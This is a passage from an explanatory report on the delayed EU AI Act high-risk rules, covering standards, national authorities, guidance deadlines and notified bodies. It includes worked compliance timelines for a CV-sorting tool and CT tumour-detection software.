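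The missed deadlines seem to meet the first condition. The second is less clearly met while the committee keeps reporting progress. The Commission also has practical reasons to wait. Drafting common specifications would require much of the same technical expertise as the committee's work, and the Commission would have to repeal them once the Official Journal cited a standard on the same subject. The European Ombudsman has asked whether the Commission would use common specifications to replace deficient standards. If the data standard has not entered its enquiry by spring 2027, the Commission should start drafting specifications for Article 10, because waiting until autumn would leave companies no time to apply them.

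### National authorities

The Act requires each member state to have a market surveillance authority, which checks systems on the market, and a notifying authority, which designates notified bodies. Member states had to name both by 2 August 2025, but many did not.

The recitals of the Omnibus do not give the number of countries that were late. Ireland was one of them. In early 2026 it was working on a bill to create an AI Office by 1 August 2026, a year after the deadline, according to Foxxe Labs' *EU Commission Delays Critical AI Act High-Risk System Guidance for Second Time*. Other countries have working authorities. They exchanged experiences of market surveillance at a November 2026 meeting of the AI Board, which brings the member states together, according to Uuk (2026), in *The EU AI Act Newsletter #115*.

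A missing authority affects the companies in the two worked examples below differently. The provider of a CV sorter doesn't need permission to launch, so it can comply even in a country with no regulator, though it will have no regulator there to ask for advice. A manufacturer that needs a notified body depends on the notifying authority in the country where that body is based, which may not be the manufacturer's own. The Act requires the Commission to publish each country's contact point and a list of notified bodies, so both companies can check these before they make plans.

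The Omnibus makes things a little easier for manufacturers. Where a product law provides for a single application, the authority that designates notified bodies under that law will also handle their applications under the AI Act, unless the country chooses a different authority. A country that has been slow to set up a new AI authority can therefore use one that has existed for years.

### The guidance calendar

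The Commission's guidance has its own timetable. The time left in this table runs from the date shown to the start of the rules.

| Document | Date | Time before 2 December 2027 | Time before 2 August 2028 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Guidelines on classification | Due 2 February 2026, draft in May 2026, final version promised by the end of 2026 | 11 months | 19 months |
| Template for the fundamental rights impact assessment | Comments until 15 January 2027, no fixed date for the final version | Less than 10½ months | Not needed |
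| Guidelines on overlap with product law | 1 August 2027 | 4 months | 12 months |
| Guidance on monitoring after the sale | 2 September 2027 | 3 months | 11 months |

The original Act allowed six months between the publication of the classification guidelines and the start of the Annex III rules. If the Commission publishes the final guidelines when it has promised to, companies will have almost a year. They can already classify most systems using the draft, so a few more weeks of delay would mainly affect borderline cases.

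The impact assessment template matters to public bodies, banks and some insurers. Uuk reports that the AI Office drafted it with help from the EU Agency for Fundamental Rights and added a notice on which deployers need it and when. Deployers will have to use the final version, which will also become an online tool. The template follows the structure of Article 27, so a university that collects the information now will probably only have to copy it into the template later.

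The guidelines on overlap with product law should explain how a manufacturer can fit the AI requirements into its existing risk and quality management. They would leave a year before the duties apply, but a manufacturer may need to submit its documents to a notified body around the day the guidelines appear. For a system that falls under both annexes, such as triage software in an emergency department, the guidelines may come only four months before the duties apply.

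The monitoring guidance leaves providers the least time before the deadline. Article 72 makes the monitoring plan part of the technical documentation, which the provider must complete before the conformity assessment. A provider of recruitment software that waits for the guidance will have three months to write the plan, finish the documentation, assess the system and register it. Under the original Act, the provider would have had a mandatory template six months in advance. The new template is voluntary (recital 41), so providers can and should write their plan in spring 2027, then compare it with the guidance in September.

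Some of the promised help has no deadline. The Commission must produce a simplified documentation form for smaller companies, guidelines on simplified quality management, and guidelines on how to apply Articles 8 to 15 and the duties of deployers. It must also request standards that let manufacturers comply with the AI Act and their product law together. Recital 21 bases these joint standards on the AI standards published in the Official Journal, but most of the AI standards needed do not exist yet, so the joint standards are unlikely to be ready by August 2028.

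### Who may assess a system

Most providers of Annex III systems assess their own compliance, with no outside review unless an authority later asks for one. They check that their quality management system meets Article 17, that the technical documentation shows compliance with Articles 8 to 15, and that they developed the AI system as documented. They then sign a declaration of conformity and attach the CE marking.

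| System | Who carries out the assessment |
|---|---|
| Annex III, except biometrics | The provider |
| Biometrics, if the provider applies standards or common specifications for all the requirements | The provider or a notified body, as the provider prefers |
| Other biometrics | A notified body |
| Products in Section A of Annex I | Whoever the product law requires, usually a notified body |

If a biometric system needs an outside check and is for police, immigration or asylum authorities, the market surveillance authority carries out the check instead of a notified body.

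Companies that sell biometric systems to private customers are in the most difficult position. By 2 December 2027, they need a notified body that a member state has designated under the AI Act, unless there is a complete set of standards or common specifications. The temporary arrangement for bodies that already check products does not cover biometrics. If the system and its underlying general-purpose model come from the same company or group, the provider applies to the Commission, which must also entrust the work to a designated notified body.

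The missing standards increase demand for notified bodies among manufacturers too. A toymaker that wants to assess its own high-risk toy needs the complete set of standards, and even one missing standard, such as the one on robustness, would prevent this. Until the set is complete, companies that used to assess their own products will join the queue for notified bodies with those that always needed an outside check.

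### The 18-month rule for notified bodies

To increase capacity, the European Parliament and Council let some notified bodies that already work under product law assess AI systems without first being designated under the AI Act. Recital 18 gives them this power for 18 months from 27 July 2026, until late January 2028. The duties for Annex I systems start on 2 August 2028, so if the recital is read literally, the power would end six months before most manufacturers are required to have their systems assessed.

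The amended Article 43(3), by contrast, gives the bodies the power without an end date and requires them to apply for designation by 28 January 2028. A body that applies on time could therefore keep assessing AI while the authority considers its application, including after August 2028. This reading should prevail because a recital cannot override an article. It also makes more sense, since the rule would otherwise help hardly anyone except makers of products that also fall under Annex III.

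Some doubt remains because the new Annex XIV states that only bodies designated under the AI Act may carry out its assessments. An authority could cite this against a body whose application is still open in summer 2028. Recital 18 also allows applications "at any time during and after" the 18 months, although the article sets a deadline. The recital and the article are consistent if a body that misses the deadline loses the temporary power but can still apply for permanent designation later.

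A body qualifies for the temporary power only if its existing designation included a check of its independence and competence, as the AI Act defines them. That check must have covered whether the body has enough staff who understand AI and data. Even a body that has tested lifts for thirty years may not have had such a check, so manufacturers should ask for written confirmation.

They should also ask which Annex XIV codes each body holds, because the codes define what it may assess. For software that marks tumours on CT scans, the relevant codes are AIP 0111, for medical devices, and AIH 0204, for AI that processes images. A body with only the first code may be the wrong choice, even if it knows hospitals well.

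### Recruitment software for 2 December 2027

Suppose a medium-sized company wants to launch a new CV sorter on the day the rules start. The grace period would apply if it sold the same product a day earlier, but its customers want one that complies. The law sets the launch conditions and the dates of the guidance. The other durations are estimates that assume the company already has a working prototype.

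| When | What the company does | What it needs from others |
|---|---|---|
| 2 December 2027 | Sells the product | – |
| November 2027 | Signs the declaration, attaches the CE marking, registers the product | A working EU database |
| October 2027 | Carries out its own conformity assessment | – |
| September 2027 | Completes the monitoring plan and technical documentation | Monitoring guidance |
| June to August 2027 | Tests accuracy, bias and human oversight on past and invented applications | Standards on accuracy and oversight, if ready |
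| April and May 2027 | Trains the final model | – |
| January to March 2027 | Examines and corrects the training data | Data standard, if ready |
| December 2026 | Defines the intended purpose, starts risk and quality management | EN 18286, already available |

This leaves no spare month, and the work on the data is the most likely to run late. The company has to find out where each set of old applications came from, whether it may use them, and whether past recruiters favoured certain groups. It often cannot check the last point, because applications rarely mention ethnic origin or disability. The Omnibus allows the company to process such sensitive data to find and correct bias, but only if synthetic or anonymised data would not be enough. It must then protect the data strictly and delete them once it has corrected the bias. Getting lawyers and engineers to agree on this can easily take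 longer than the analysis.

The company will not train the final model in April if, in February, it still cannot say where part of its data came from or has no way to compare results for different groups. A customer's refusal to let the company use its old applications is also an early sign of trouble. So is a series of small corrections that each improve the result for one group and worsen it for another, because that usually means the company needs new data.

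A lack of outside help is a smaller risk here, because the company can finish every step without a new standard. It might have to repeat some tests if the data standard appears in autumn with stricter methods. The employers that buy the sorter also need time to choose and train the people who will oversee it, so they should receive the instructions in October, before the invoice.

### A medical device for 2 August 2028

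The second company makes a new program that marks possible tumours on CT scans. It already sells other devices and knows device law procedures. Suppose its notified body needs eleven months to assess the file and ask questions, though a busy one could take longer.

| When | What the company does | What it needs from others |
|---|---|---|
| 2 August 2028 | Sells the product | – |
| July 2028 | Receives the certificate, signs the declaration | The notified body's decision |
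| August 2027 to June 2028 | Answers questions and supplies further tests | A notified body with the right staff and codes |
| July 2027 | Submits the file | – |
| May and June 2027 | Tests the program on scans from other hospitals and machines | Hospitals willing to share scans |
| February to April 2027 | Compares its device documentation with Articles 9 to 15, checks whether the scans leave out groups of patients | Data standard, if ready |
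| December 2026 and January 2027 | Chooses a notified body and reserves a start date | Confirmation that the body may assess AI |

The company has less time than it appears, because the file must be ready in July 2027, five months before the CV sorter's launch. The guidelines on overlap with product law, the monitoring guidance and any relief from duties that device law already covers may all come later. The company therefore has to prepare its file without them, and then perhaps simplify it during the assessment.

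The notified body's assessment is the step most likely to run late, since the company can't speed it up by working harder. The worst outcome is that the training data fail the requirements, because Annex VII of the AI Act then requires the company to retrain the program before it can apply for a new assessment. A company that learns in March 2028 that its data have failed will miss the August deadline.

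The first sign of a delay would be a notified body that offers no start date in early 2027. Later, the company should ask whether the body has applied for designation under the AI Act. If it hasn't by autumn 2027, it may be planning to give up AI work or to apply only in the last weeks of January. The body may also ask for full access to the training scans. A manufacturer whose hospital contracts don't allow this should renegotiate them before July, because negotiating with thirty hospitals during an assessment could delay it by months.

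Most of this preparation would still be useful if the revision of medical device law moved the AI requirements into that law, because the new requirements would have to take account of the same articles.

### Could the dates move again?

The deadlines in the amended Article 113 do not depend on the standards, so they will not move automatically if the standards are late. As in 2026, only another regulation that enters into force before the duties apply could postpone them.

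The Omnibus took 250 days from proposal to entry into force. At that speed, the Commission would have to propose a second delay by 27 March 2027 for the Annex III rules, and by 26 November 2027 for Annex I. A bill that changed only the dates could pass much faster. The EU's postponement of its sustainability rules took 50 days, a pace that would allow a proposal for Annex III as late as mid-October 2027. The December deadline could therefore still move even if the Commission has proposed nothing by April, but companies can't wait until October to start working on their data.

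In late 2026, there was little sign of a campaign to delay the deadlines again. Uuk's summaries of the November meetings of the AI Board and of the Advisory Forum, which represents companies and civil society, mention no discussion of another delay. Raposo's criticism in September was more about how demanding the requirements were than when they would start. Three civil society groups, two members of the Parliament and several researchers urged EU leaders to enforce the Act fully, but their letter was about the most capable general-purpose models rather than high-risk systems.

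The argument for a delay that succeeded in 2026 could return quickly. If the Official Journal has cited only two or three standards by summer 2027, companies will again say that they lack what they need. Legislators would find it harder to agree to another delay, because they justified the fixed dates partly as a way to avoid one and, unlike in 2026, could be blamed for having already moved the date. The Commission could also adopt common specifications instead, which was hardly possible in the last months before August 2026.

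A second general delay is possible but not likely enough to plan around. A narrower delay seems more plausible, for instance for biometric systems if there are too few notified bodies to assess them, because their providers would then be unable to comply. The number of bodies with biometric codes in the Commission's public list in spring 2027 will be a better indication of how likely that delay is than politicians' statements about the dates.
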